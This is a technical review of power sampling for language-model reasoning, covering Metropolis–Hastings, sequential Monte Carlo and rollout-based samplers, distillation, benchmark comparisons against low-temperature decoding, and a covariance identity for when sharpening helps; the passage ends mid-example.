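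Some of these cliffs must be noise. The success probability before a token is the average of the success probabilities after each possible next token, weighted by how likely each token is. So if the model writes a token that had probability q, the success probability can fall by at most 1 − q. The percentages that Ko and colleagues report imply that about 207 of the 709 cliff tokens had a probability above 99%, so the true drop at each of those tokens was less than 0.01. Testing every position in a long solution can be expected to produce some false alarms. Ko and colleagues instead treat these near-certain tokens as a genuine type of cliff, and attribute their weak effect in training to the difficulty of changing such high probabilities.

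Other cliffs were clearly real. Ko and colleagues took incorrect solutions and sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff token. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, a set of school-level problems, 60% of continuations succeeded from before the token and 23% from after it. But the average difference was below 18 percentage points in 10 of the 19 combinations of model and benchmark, which again suggests that the original estimates exaggerated many of the drops. If a cliff must be a drop of at least half, 80 cliff tokens remain, about one for every twenty solutions. Sampling error alone would very rarely produce a drop that large.

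Lowering the temperature makes a cliff token less likely if it was an unlucky draw, but can make it more likely if it was already the model's first choice. Both cases seem to be common. Tokens other than the first choice made up less than 5% of all tokens but 18% to 62% of cliff tokens, depending on the model. When near-certain tokens are excluded, the model's first choice accounted for about a third of cliff tokens in the Llama models and about 60% or more in the Qwen3 models, although noise probably affects these shares too.

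The power distribution would avoid a first-choice cliff only if the continuations after the cliff token were sufficiently more spread out than those after a better alternative. Ko and colleagues measured uncertainty at the cliff token, but not over the continuations that follow it. Zhou and colleagues came somewhat closer to measuring this spread in an experiment on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. They resampled solutions 16 times from positions where the model's next-token uncertainty had just risen sharply, and from positions where it had barely risen or had fallen. The number of distinct final answers averaged 63% of the number of samples after sharp rises and 47% at the other positions. Sharp rises in uncertainty therefore tend to mark consequential choices, but the experiment did not compare the continuations of right and wrong tokens at the same position.

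## How samples are drawn from the power distribution

Exact sampling from the power distribution is possible only for very short responses. At α = 4, the procedure draws four complete responses at a time until all four match. Each attempt succeeds with probability Z_α, which is about 1 in 24 in the example with A1, B1 and B2. For a response of 600 independent tokens, each with an order-4 Rényi entropy of 0.1 nats, about one attempt in 10^78 would succeed. Sampling one token at a time avoids failed attempts, but it requires computing C(v) for every candidate token by summing the powered probabilities of all its continuations.

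Comparing two finished responses is much easier, because the unknown Z_α cancels from the ratio of their probabilities under the power distribution. One run of the model over each response gives the probabilities needed to compute that ratio. Practical samplers therefore work with unnormalised probabilities. They reach the power distribution only in the limit of unlimited computation, so an experiment on power sampling tests the distribution the sampler has reached when it stops.

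### Metropolis–Hastings

Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which dates from 1953. It starts with a complete response and revises it repeatedly, producing a sequence of responses known as a Markov chain. Each step works as follows:

1. Pick a position in the current response x at random, with every position equally likely.
2. Keep the tokens before that position and have the model rewrite the rest, which gives a new response x′.
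3. Switch to x′ with the probability below, and otherwise keep x.

min{1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)]}

Here q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current response is x. The powered probabilities favour the more likely response. The q terms correct for the rewriting procedure producing some responses more often than others.

Karan and Du got their best results on reasoning tasks when the model rewrote at the matching low temperature, τ = 1/α. This choice also simplifies the acceptance ratio. The low-temperature probability of a passage is its powered probability divided by the product of its step normalisers, so the powered probabilities cancel. The ratio is then the product of the step normalisers along the new passage, divided by the product along the old one.

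In the A and B example, a proposal to replace B1 with A1 always succeeds, while the reverse succeeds one time in eight. Suppose the chain starts from a low-temperature sample and each step is equally likely to rewrite from the first token or the second. The chance that the response starts with A is initially 16%, and rises to 28% after two steps, 51% after ten and 59% after twenty, compared with 61% under the power distribution. A chain that stops early therefore keeps some of the bias of low-temperature sampling. Ji and colleagues observed the same bias in a toy arithmetic problem, where a model chooses between planning and guessing.

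Metropolis–Hastings eventually converges to the power distribution, because a rewrite from the first token can produce any response. However, the number of steps needed to get close to it, called the mixing time, can grow exponentially with the length of the response.

### Growing the response in blocks

Karan and Du build each response in blocks of 192 tokens to avoid starting from a poor complete response. The model writes the first block at low temperature, and the sampler runs ten Metropolis–Hastings steps on it. The model then adds another block, and the sampler runs ten steps on the whole text so far. This continues until the response ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

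At each stage the sampler targets a distribution proportional to p(w)^α, where w is the text written so far. The power distribution over complete responses also multiplies p(w)^α by the sum of p(c | w)^α over all possible continuations c. If the blocks in the A and B example were one token long, the first stage would favor B, as low temperature does. Later stages can undo that choice because a rewrite may begin at any earlier position, but they have only a limited number of steps to do so.

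The cost follows from the average length of a rewrite. When the text is k blocks of B tokens long, a random cut leaves about kB/2 tokens to rewrite. With N steps per stage and a final length of T tokens, adding up the stages gives approximately

N · T² / (4B) tokens

Responses to MATH500 problems averaged 679 tokens in Karan and Du's experiments. With N = 10 and B = 192, the formula gives about 6,000 generated tokens, 8.84 times as many as ordinary decoding. This approximation leaves out the initial writing of each block and a smaller term from the sum. The fuller formula in *Power-SMC*, 1 + N(T/B + 1)/4, gives about 12 times as many for the same settings. Both multiples grow with the length of the response, reaching 40 and 43.5 respectively at the full 3,072 tokens.

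Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a model on several attempts at each problem. Karan and Du estimate that power sampling uses about as much compute per problem as one epoch of GRPO with eight attempts per problem. But power sampling needs its extra compute every time someone asks a question, while training is done only once.

The steps also must run one after another, since each rewrite depends on whether the sampler accepted the previous one. *Power-SMC* calculates that even if every rewrite stayed within the latest block, ten steps per block would require at least six times the work of ordinary decoding. This restriction would also prevent the sampler from correcting earlier blocks.

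### Choosing where to rewrite

When cuts are chosen uniformly at random, rewrites rarely change an early decision in a long response. If the model chooses induction at token 10 of a 600-token proof, only one rewrite in sixty starts early enough to change the approach. Most of the others revise details of the induction. Zhou and colleagues therefore choose cuts where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just risen.

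They measure this uncertainty by the Shannon entropy h of the next-token distribution. The probability of cutting at position m is proportional to max(0, hₘ − hₘ₋₁)^β, with β = 4 in their experiments, so most cuts fall where entropy rises sharply. They use the rise rather than the entropy itself because entropy often stays high for several tokens after a decision. Computing these probabilities requires no extra model runs, since the sampler already evaluates the next-token distributions.

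Changing where cuts fall would normally change the distribution that the chain converges to. To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues multiply the acceptance ratio by the probability of choosing the same cut in the new response, divided by the probability of choosing it in the old one. Their convergence argument also requires that every position can be selected. The rule never selects positions where entropy does not rise, but they point out that adding a tiny constant to every position's weight fixes this.

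The entropy-based sampler provably mixes much faster than the uniform sampler in an idealised model of reasoning. Every response passes through k decision points, with no uncertainty between them, and entropy rises by the same amount at each decision point and nowhere else. All complete responses are about equally probable under the power distribution. The entropy-based sampler then mixes in a number of steps proportional to k, while the uniform sampler needs a number at least proportional to T/b, where T is the response length in tokens and b is the position of the first decision. If a 600-token response has five decisions, the first at token 10, then k is 5 and T/b is 60.

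The theorem leaves out the growing blocks, which reduce the uniform sampler's disadvantage. While the text is only 192 tokens long, a uniform cut falls within the first 10 tokens about 5% of the time. With ten steps at each stage up to 600 tokens, the sampler has about a 68% chance of resampling the decision at least once, although it may reject every alternative. The theorem also assumes that responses are nearly equally probable, which excludes the strong differences in probability that make sharpening worthwhile.

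Zhou and colleagues' experiments suggest that the standard settings do not reach the power distribution. On MATH500, the entropy-based sampler produced responses with higher log-probabilities under Qwen2.5-Math-7B than the uniform sampler did. At least one sampler had therefore not converged, because both have the same target and would otherwise have produced the same range of log-probabilities. This is consistent with Talwar and colleagues' argument that existing samplers do not reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation.

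Parallel tempering, an older Monte Carlo technique, addresses the same bottleneck by running several chains with different exponents, such as 1, 2 and 4. The chain with exponent 1 samples from the reference model and changes approach easily, while the chain with exponent 4 is more likely to get stuck. Every so often, the sampler proposes that two chains exchange responses. If a chain with exponent a holds x and a chain with a larger exponent b holds x′, the exchange goes ahead with probability

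min{1, (p(x) / p(x′))^(b−a)}

When the sampler proposes an exchange, it always accepts if the sharper chain would receive the more probable response, and only sometimes if it would receive the less probable one. This rule preserves each chain's target distribution, so the sharpest chain still converges to the power distribution. However, the extra chains require more computation, and convergence in the limit does not guarantee good samples after a fixed number of exchanges.

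### Weighting many candidates

*Power-SMC* replaces the single, repeatedly revised response with 64 candidates that grow in parallel. It uses sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that give each candidate a weight to correct for how the sampler generated it. When a candidate with text w gains a token v, its weight increases or decreases by the factor

p(v | w)^α / q(v | w)

where q is the distribution from which the sampler drew the token. If q is the low-temperature distribution with τ = 1/α, then q(v | w) = p(v | w)^α / z(w), and the factor is exactly the step normaliser z(w). Over a complete response, these factors multiply to the product of normalisers that separates the two distributions.

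At the end, the sampler picks one candidate with probability proportional to its weight. With one candidate, the weight has no effect and the output is an ordinary low-temperature sample. In the A and B example, A1 has eight times the weight of B1 or B2. The chance of getting A is 27% with two candidates, 40% with four and 60% with 64. The output's distribution approaches the power distribution as the number of candidates grows.

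*Power-SMC* proves that τ = 1/α is the token-proposal temperature that minimises the variance of each weight update. Given the text so far, the update is z(w) whichever token the sampler draws, so its variance is zero. Updates still differ between candidates because their texts differ. At α = 4, if one candidate's next-token Rényi entropies add up to two nats less than another's, its weight is about 400 times as large.

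Over a long response, a few candidates can therefore end up with nearly all the weight, which is called weight collapse, and the computation spent on the rest is largely wasted. Weight collapse is usually detected with the effective sample size, 1/ΣW², where the W are the weights rescaled to add up to one. It is 64 when all 64 candidates have equal weight, and close to 1 when one dominates. *Power-SMC* checks it every 64 tokens. If it has fallen below 32, the sampler copies heavily weighted candidates, discards lightly weighted ones and resets all the weights to be equal.

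Resampling directs computation towards promising candidates, but it selects them based only on the text written so far. It can discard a candidate that has just passed through an uncertain stretch, even if the rest of its response would have been almost certain. Copies also share their earlier text, so the 64 candidates soon come from far fewer starting points. On average, about 14 candidates survived each round of resampling.

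*Power-SMC* reduces early collapse by raising the exponent gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens. The sampler reweights the candidates as the exponent rises, so the final target stays the same. In a test on MATH500, the gradual schedule increased the effective sample size at token 64 from 14.5 to 27.5.

The table gives the running times that *Power-SMC* measured on MATH500, as multiples of ordinary decoding with the same model.

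| Model | Low temperature | Metropolis–Hastings | Sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.24 | 28.30 | 1.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.00 | 18.20 | 1.46 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.91 | 16.12 | 3.14 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.97 | 19.34 | 1.55 |

Across four benchmarks, Metropolis–Hastings took 10.3 to 43.0 times as long as ordinary decoding, and sequential Monte Carlo took 0.76 to 3.14 times as long. The wait is shorter with sequential Monte Carlo because a graphics processor handles the candidates together, even though the method processes 64 tokens for every token of the answer, about five times as many as Metropolis–Hastings does for a 679-token response under Karan and Du's settings. This suits someone running one prompt on an otherwise idle machine better than a busy service that could use the same capacity for other users' requests. Memory use rose only from 15.45 to 18.38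 gigabytes for Qwen2.5-7B, because candidates with the same earlier text shared stored computations.

### Estimating what each token leads to

Low temperature is the best way to propose tokens only for a sampler that cannot look ahead. The exact next-token formula gives each candidate token v the weight p(v | w)^α · C(v), and low temperature leaves out C(v), the sum over continuations. Tomihari and Sato's Proposition 2 concerns the best one-step proposal for the power distribution itself, which needs this sum. A sampler that drew every token from the exact formula would produce the power distribution directly. It would need only one candidate sequence, because all of them would have the same final weight, Z_α. But computing C(v) for the first token is as hard as the original problem.

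Ji and colleagues estimate C(v) instead. C(v) is the average of p(c | w v)^(α−1) over continuations c drawn from the reference model, so a sampler can estimate it by generating a few continuations, called rollouts, and averaging p(c | w v)^(α−1) over them. Their basic algorithm considers only the K most probable next tokens and generates M rollouts for each. It then multiplies each token's powered probability by its estimated C(v), rescales the results to add up to one, and draws a token.

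Generating 64 rollouts for every token would be extremely slow, so the sampler used in the experiments works in blocks of 192 tokens. The reference model generates several candidate blocks, and the sampler keeps the eight most probable. It then extends each of these with eight rollouts of limited length and chooses one block using the estimated weights.

Each estimate of C(v) is correct on average, but dividing one estimate by the sum of the others introduces a bias proportional to 1/M. Ji and colleagues reduce this to 1/M² with the jackknife, a standard correction that recomputes the result with each rollout left out in turn. They acknowledge that the correction can occasionally produce negative probabilities. In the worst case, the constants in these bounds grow exponentially with the remaining length, but they consider that case unrealistic for trained models.

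With only eight rollouts, the estimates can still be very poor. Suppose one continuation has probability 0.01 and the remaining 99% is spread over millions of others. At α = 4, nearly all of C(v) comes from that one continuation. Eight rollouts miss it about 92% of the time, which makes the estimate far too low. If exactly one rollout produces it, the estimate is about twelve times too high.

The practical version has further biases. It considers only eight candidate blocks, and stopping a rollout early amounts to assuming that the text after it is certain. The candidates come from the reference model, which already produces likely blocks more often, so weighting them by p^α sharpens them more than the exact formula requires. Weighting by p^(α−1) would correct for how they were drawn. The sampler also cannot revise a block after choosing it.

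Even so, the method was considerably faster than Metropolis–Hastings in Ji and colleagues' tests. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, it took 0.22 minutes per prompt, while Metropolis–Hastings took 2.5 minutes. The gap was narrower with DeepSeek-Math-7B on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the times were 0.25 and 0.63 minutes. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the method averaged 0.36 minutes and Metropolis–Hastings averaged 4.1.

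In their toy problem, the rollout method also came closer to the power distribution than Metropolis–Hastings did on a small budget. But that problem has only four possible responses, so a few rollouts cover most of the possible outcomes. For long responses, the method approaches the power distribution only as the number of candidates and the number and length of rollouts all increase.

### Paying for the look-ahead during training

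Distillation does the computation for looking ahead during training instead of when the model answers. A developer trains a second model, the student, so that its ordinary next-token probabilities reproduce the power distribution. In the A and B example, a perfectly trained student would start with A 61% of the time at temperature 1 without generating any alternatives, because its next-token probabilities would already include the effect of C(v).

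In power self-distillation, the student starts as a copy of the reference model and trains on samples from the power distribution. Training minimises the average of −log q(y) over those samples, where q(y) is the probability the student gives to a response y. This average is lowest when q equals the power distribution. But if the samples come from ten steps of Metropolis–Hastings, the student learns the ten-step distribution, including any bias that remains.

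On-policy distillation avoids the need for such samples. The student writes its own responses, the reference model scores them, and training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(q ‖ P_α) = E_q[log q(y) − α log p(y)] + log Z_α

The last term does not depend on the student, so it does not affect training. Minimising the rest is the same as maximising the RLHF objective with log p(y) as the reward and β = 1/(α − 1). For example, β is one third when α = 4.

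The training signal for each token has to include the probability of what comes later. A student trained to match the sharpened next-token distribution, p(v | w)^α / z(w), at every step would only learn to imitate low-temperature sampling, because those step-by-step probabilities define the low-temperature distribution. In the example, the student would learn to start with A 16% of the time.

In on-policy training, the student learns only from responses it writes. If it rarely generates the opening tokens of a very probable response, it may never sample that response, and limited training can leave it concentrated on a few others. After either kind of distillation, generating a response takes no more compute than ordinary decoding with a model of the same size. The student must still generalise to prompts outside its training data, and ordinary decoding has no acceptance step or importance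 weights to correct its errors there.

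## Measured differences between power sampling and low temperature

Karan and Du's main experiment compares power sampling with low temperature on three models and three sets of problems with checkable answers. MATH500 tests mathematics, and the version of GPQA they used has 198 multiple-choice science questions. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and a response solves one if its code passes every test. Karan and Du used their Metropolis–Hastings sampler with α = 4, and included models trained with GRPO on MATH problems for comparison. The table gives the percentage of problems each method solved with a single response.

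| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
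| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling beat low temperature in all nine cases, by an average of 6.6 percentage points. But low temperature alone improved on ordinary sampling by an average of 14.1 points, about two thirds of power sampling's total gain over ordinary sampling. Low temperature's share of that gain was between 62% and 77% in every case except Phi-3.5 on GPQA, where it was 22%.

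Some of the gaps are small. With Qwen2.5-7B, power sampling answered 63 GPQA questions correctly and low temperature answered 60. The gap on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B is larger, at 29 of 500 problems.

Karan and Du also varied the number of Metropolis–Hastings steps, and the results link the extra gain to the sampler's revisions. With no steps, their procedure is low-temperature sampling. Taking two steps per block raised MATH500 accuracy by 3 to 4 points, and going from two to ten added at most another 3 to 4, after which accuracy levelled off. The exponent mattered less. Results were best at α = 4 but fairly stable for any α of 2 or more.

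The results were more mixed on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general requests such as writing a film review. GPT-4-turbo judges each response against one of its own, and the score is the percentage of wins, adjusted for length. Power sampling scored 2.88 against 2.09 for low temperature with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 8.59 against 5.29 with Qwen2.5-7B. With Qwen2.5-7B, low temperature also did worse than ordinary sampling, which scored 7.05. With Phi-3.5, however, low temperature scored higher than power sampling, at 18.15 against 17.65.

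For AlpacaEval, Karan and Du sampled the proposed rewrites at a temperature of 0.5 because this worked better than 0.25. A chain that stops after ten steps keeps some of the bias of its proposals, so part of power sampling's advantage on AlpacaEval may come from the higher proposal temperature.

### Replications and reused figures

Tomihari and Sato reran the MATH500 comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Karan and Du's sampler and default settings. They used four random seeds and set the low temperature to 0.25 to match α = 4. They report the average log-probability per token under the reference model, and the accuracy when the response with the highest average is chosen from the four seeds for each problem. They also tested a student model trained by power self-distillation on samples for 500 other MATH problems.

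| Model and method | Accuracy, single response (± standard deviation) | Average log-probability per token | Accuracy, likeliest of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, ordinary | 50.8 ± 1.6 | −0.316 | 68.0 |
| Reference model, low temperature | 68.3 ± 1.4 | −0.061 | 75.6 |
| Reference model, power sampling | 71.4 ± 0.6 | −0.077 | 74.2 |
| Student, ordinary | 64.3 ± 2.5 | −0.089 | 76.4 |
| Student, low temperature | 72.2 ± 0.9 | −0.043 | 76.8 |

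In Tomihari and Sato's runs, power sampling again beat low temperature, but by 3.1 points, about half the 5.8 that Karan and Du found. Ordinary sampling and low temperature scored close to what Karan and Du reported, so most of the difference comes from power sampling, which scored 71.4% instead of 74.8%. Random variation probably doesn't explain this, since Tomihari and Sato's four runs varied by much less.

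Low temperature produced the more probable text, with an average log-probability of −0.061 per token against −0.077 for power sampling. The gap is about the size of the low-temperature result's standard deviation, so it could be noise. But even exact samples from the power distribution could show this pattern. Suppose a model has two responses beginning with *a*, each with probability 0.35, and one beginning with *b*, with probability 0.30. At α = 4, low temperature chooses *a* 97% of the time and the power distribution chooses it 79% of the time, so low temperature gives more probable responses on average. The power distribution also depends on a response's total log-probability, whereas these figures are averages per token.

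Several later papers report the same comparison, but many of their figures are not new evidence. For the two Qwen2.5 models, Ji and colleagues' results for ordinary sampling, low temperature and power sampling are identical to Karan and Du's. The same is true of the MATH500 figures in *Power-SMC* for the three models it shares with Karan and Du. Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, report figures that match Ji and colleagues' to the third decimal place on every shared benchmark. The figures for the GRPO models also match, although Meng and colleagues say they trained their own.

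*Power-SMC* has new results for 13 other combinations of model and benchmark, including some with Qwen3-4B, a newer model, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Power sampling with Metropolis–Hastings beat low temperature in 12 of them, and its average advantage across all 13 was 4.9 points. The exception was Phi-3.5 on HumanEval, where low temperature scored 65.9% and power sampling scored 62.8%. Karan and Du had found a 14.7-point advantage for power sampling with the same model and benchmark, the largest in their table.

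The scores for ordinary sampling also differ between the two experiments. Phi-3.5 solved 21.3% of the HumanEval problems in Karan and Du's test and 51.8% in *Power-SMC*, and Qwen2.5-7B solved 32.9% and 64.0%. Differences this large suggest that the prompt, or the way the software extracts code from a response, strongly affects the score.

Low temperature and power sampling may both raise accuracy partly by making answers easier for software to extract, which would not require better reasoning. On GPQA, *Power-SMC* used a strict program to extract answers, and ordinary sampling scored between 19.2% and 23.2%. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the program probably marked many unreadable answers as wrong. Meng and colleagues note that DeepSeek-Math-7B often fails to give its final answer in a form their software can read.

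### Other models and harder problems

Ji and colleagues extended the comparison to DeepSeek-Math-7B, with and without GRPO tuning, and to Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in any of these experiments. They tested Metropolis–Hastings and their own rollout sampler.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Metropolis–Hastings | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, MATH500 | 57.7 | 68.2 | 73.8 | 74.8 |
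| Qwen2.5-32B, HumanEval | 39.2 | 50.7 | 56.7 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, GPQA | 37.6 | 41.4 | 38.3 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH500 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 42.4 | 46.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, HumanEval | 41.5 | 42.7 | 47.0 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GPQA | 33.3 | 43.0 | 34.5 | 36.4 |
| Tuned DeepSeek, MATH500 | 49.2 | 41.2 | 49.4 | 50.2 |
| Tuned DeepSeek, HumanEval | 52.4 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 54.9 |
| Tuned DeepSeek, GPQA | 33.3 | 30.3 | 34.9 | 36.4 |

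With the 32-billion-parameter model, Metropolis–Hastings beat low temperature by about 6 points on both MATH500 and HumanEval, much as it did with the smaller Qwen models, but low temperature did better on GPQA by 3.1 points. Low temperature also beat both power samplers on GPQA with DeepSeek-Math-7B, by 8.5 and 6.6 points. It lost that advantage with the tuned version, lowering accuracy on GPQA and reducing it by 8 points on MATH500. Power sampling left the tuned model's results nearly unchanged or improved them slightly.

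Qwen2.5-32B's HumanEval score depended heavily on the sampler. It was 56.7% with Metropolis–Hastings and 79.3% with the rollout method, though both are meant to sample from the power distribution with α = 4. Sampling error is only a few points with 164 problems, so at least one method was far from that distribution, and we cannot infer from either score how well the exact distribution would do.

Metropolis–Hastings had its largest advantage over low temperature on DeepMind500, a set of mathematics problems that Meng and colleagues assembled from an older dataset. Qwen2.5-7B solved 25.0% with ordinary sampling, 34.2% at low temperature and 53.7% with Metropolis–Hastings, so low temperature gave about a third of the improvement that Metropolis–Hastings did. The gap between the two methods was smaller for Qwen2.5-Math-7B (48.2% at low temperature and 57.4% with Metropolis–Hastings) and DeepSeek-Math-7B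 (26.9% and 30.7%).

### Newer models

Low temperature helps much less with recent models, which are often already tuned for reasoning. Theodoropoulos and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on six benchmarks each, including recent problems from the AIME mathematics competition and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Across these twelve cases, low temperature scored an average of 0.3 points higher than ordinary sampling, and standard power sampling scored an average of 2.1 points higher than low temperature.

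Most of that second gain came from programming. On LiveCodeBench, power sampling beat low temperature by 10.3 points with Qwen3-4B and 5.1 with Qwen3-8B. On MATH500, it scored below low temperature with both models, by 1.6 and 2.4 points. *Power-SMC* also reports no benefit from low temperature for Qwen3-4B, whose average accuracy across four benchmarks fell slightly. Metropolis–Hastings then added 5.6 points.

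With Qwen3.5-9B, the newest model in the comparison, low temperature beat standard power sampling on all three benchmarks. The scores were 81.8% against 77.6% on GPQA, 84.3% against 78.7% on AIME and 82.4% against 82.0% on LiveCodeBench. Across the three models, low temperature scored higher in six of the 15 cases.

Some of these losses may come from a flaw that Theodoropoulos and colleagues found in Karan and Du's implementation. When the sampler rewrites part of a response, it cannot go past the response's current length. A rewrite can therefore shorten the response, but no later rewrite at that stage can lengthen it again. In one two-token example, the flawed sampler eventually produces only one-token outputs, even though the power distribution gives two-token responses a third of the probability.

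The flaw did not noticeably shorten responses in Karan and Du's experiment. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling averaged 679 tokens per response, compared with 600 for ordinary sampling. The flaw could matter more for newer models that write longer solutions.

Theodoropoulos and colleagues' own sampler lets a rewrite run up to a fixed maximum length and adds parallel tempering. It beat low temperature in all 15 cases, by an average of 5.4 points. To test whether the extra computation alone explained this, they also ran a single chain for enough extra steps to generate as many tokens as the sampler did. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B, including the longer chain on the four benchmarks where they tested it.

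| Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Standard power sampling | Longer single chain | Parallel tempering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 83.9 | 84.6 | 82.2 | 85.6 | 88.0 |
| GPQA | 55.8 | 54.5 | 57.6 | 59.1 | 60.1 |
| AIME | 72.7 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 75.3 | 78.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 48.1 | 48.4 | 53.5 | 54.9 | 58.4 |
| HumanEval | 84.9 | 87.2 | 90.7 | – | 94.9 |
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 95.0 | 95.2 | – | 95.5 |

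The longer chain scored higher than low temperature on all four benchmarks, including MATH500, where the standard power sampler had scored lower. Sharpening complete responses can evidently help even a strong model, given enough computation. But the test matches computation only between power samplers, and low temperature still generates a single response with a small fraction of that computation.

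### Comparisons at equal compute

A fairer test would let low temperature generate several responses and then choose among them. Tomihari and Sato come close to this by taking the likeliest of four low-temperature responses. Generating four responses takes about four times as much computation as generating one ordinary response, while one run of Metropolis–Hastings takes roughly 9 to 12 times as much. Choosing the likeliest of four was also more accurate, at 75.6% against 71.4% for Metropolis–Hastings.

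Selecting the most likely of four responses raised accuracy by 7.3 points for low temperature and 2.8 points for power sampling. Selection probably adds less to power sampling because the sampler has already compared many alternatives by the time it returns a response. After selection, low temperature scored 75.6% and power sampling 74.2%. The difference is seven problems out of 500, too few to establish that low temperature is better, but the four power samples took around ten times as much computation.

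The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. The middle column gives the approximate amount of text generated, as a multiple of one ordinary response. The results come from different experiments, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

| Method | Text generated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary response | 1 | 49.6–50.8 |
| One low-temperature response | 1 | 68.3–69.0 |
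| Likeliest of 4 ordinary responses | 4 | 68.0 |
| Likeliest of 4 low-temperature responses | 4 | 75.6 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 9–12 | 71.4–74.8 |
| Most common answer among 16 responses | 16 | 78.9 |
| Likeliest of 32 ordinary responses | 32 | 68.4 |
| Likeliest of 64 ordinary responses | 64 | 71.4 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 64 candidates | 64 | 76.1 |

Majority voting, which Ji and colleagues tested with 16 responses, is the most accurate method in the table. It does not use the probabilities of complete responses. Elsewhere, on GPQA with Qwen2.5-7B, voting scored 28.2%, below both low temperature and power sampling.

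*Power-SMC* compares its sampler, which uses 64 candidates, with a control that draws 64 responses from the unmodified reference model and keeps the most likely one. The sampler beat this control in all six comparisons, with a margin of 4.7 points on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. However, the sampler draws most of its tokens at low temperature, and the control does not. The most likely of 64 low-temperature responses would be a closer match, and Tomihari and Sato's result with only four suggests that it would be much harder to beat.

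*Power-SMC* tested its sampler with and without resampling. Without it, the sampler grew 64 candidates independently and made a weighted choice among them at the end. Accuracy on MATH500 was 72.6%, compared with 69.0% for a single low-temperature response. Turning resampling on raised it to 76.2%. This suggests that about half of the gain over low temperature came from the weighted choice among finished responses and half from redirecting computation while the candidates were still growing.

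These results weaken the case for spending extra compute on Metropolis–Hastings, at least on this benchmark. They do not show that token-level sharpening alone is enough, because choosing the likeliest of several responses uses the probability of each complete response, which low temperature does not use. This choice is a crude form of sequence-level sharpening, applied to candidates that low temperature has already improved. The results fit well with Talwar and colleagues' argument that most of the benefit comes from selecting high-probability responses.

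The choice of temperature leaves another gap in the evidence. Tomihari and Sato, Ji and colleagues and *Power-SMC* all fix the low temperature at 0.25, to match α = 4. This is the right setting for studying the effect of normalising once instead of at every token. But someone choosing between the methods could use any temperature, and 0.25 may not be the best for a given model and task.

Tomihari and Sato distilled a power sampler into a student model, which needs training beforehand but then uses the same compute to answer as the reference model. At low temperature, with one response each, the student scored 72.2% on MATH500 and the reference model scored 68.3%. The student's advantage depends on combining distillation from the power sampler with low temperature. With ordinary sampling it scored only 64.3%, compared with 71.4% for the power sampler itself.

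## When the more probable response is the worse one

Sharpening makes probable responses more common. It improves a model's output only if the more probable responses also tend to be better, which the definition of the power distribution doesn't guarantee. For a given prompt, the effect of a small increase in α on average quality depends on the covariance between a response's quality and its log-probability.

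### The covariance identity

Let r(y) be the true quality of a response, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average quality of samples from the power distribution is

R(α) = Σ_y P_α(y) · r(y)

To see how R changes with α, start with a single response. The logarithm of its probability is α log p(y) − log Z_α. As α rises, the first term changes at the rate log p(y). The second changes at the rate E_α[log p], the average log-probability of samples from the power distribution, because differentiating Z_α = Σ p^α multiplies each term by log p. Therefore

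dP_α(y)/dα = P_α(y) · (log p(y) − E_α[log p])

Responses with above-average log-probability become more common, and the rest become rarer. Multiplying by r(y) and summing over all responses gives

dR/dα = E_α[r · (log p − E_α[log p])] = Cov_α(r, log p)

This identity is Proposition 4 of Tomihari and Sato. More sharpening helps when the covariance between quality and log-probability is positive and hurts when it is negative. The identity is exact, but it applies to one prompt at a time, and the covariance is computed over samples from P_α rather than from the reference model, so its sign can change as α grows.

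Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, rewrite the identity for answers that are either right or wrong. R is then the accuracy, and

dR/dα = R(1 − R) · δ(α)

where δ(α) is the average log-probability of correct responses minus that of wrong ones, both under the power distribution. They also show that as α grows without limit, δ approaches the difference between the log-probabilities of the single most probable correct response and the single most probable wrong one. If δ starts positive but this limit is negative, sharpening helps at first and eventually hurts.

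Suppose a model assigns probability 0.20 to each of two correct solutions, 0.25 to one wrong solution, and 0.01 to each of 35 other wrong solutions.

| α | Accuracy under the power distribution |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.548 |
| 4 | 0.450 |
| 8 | 0.251 |
| 16 | 0.053 |

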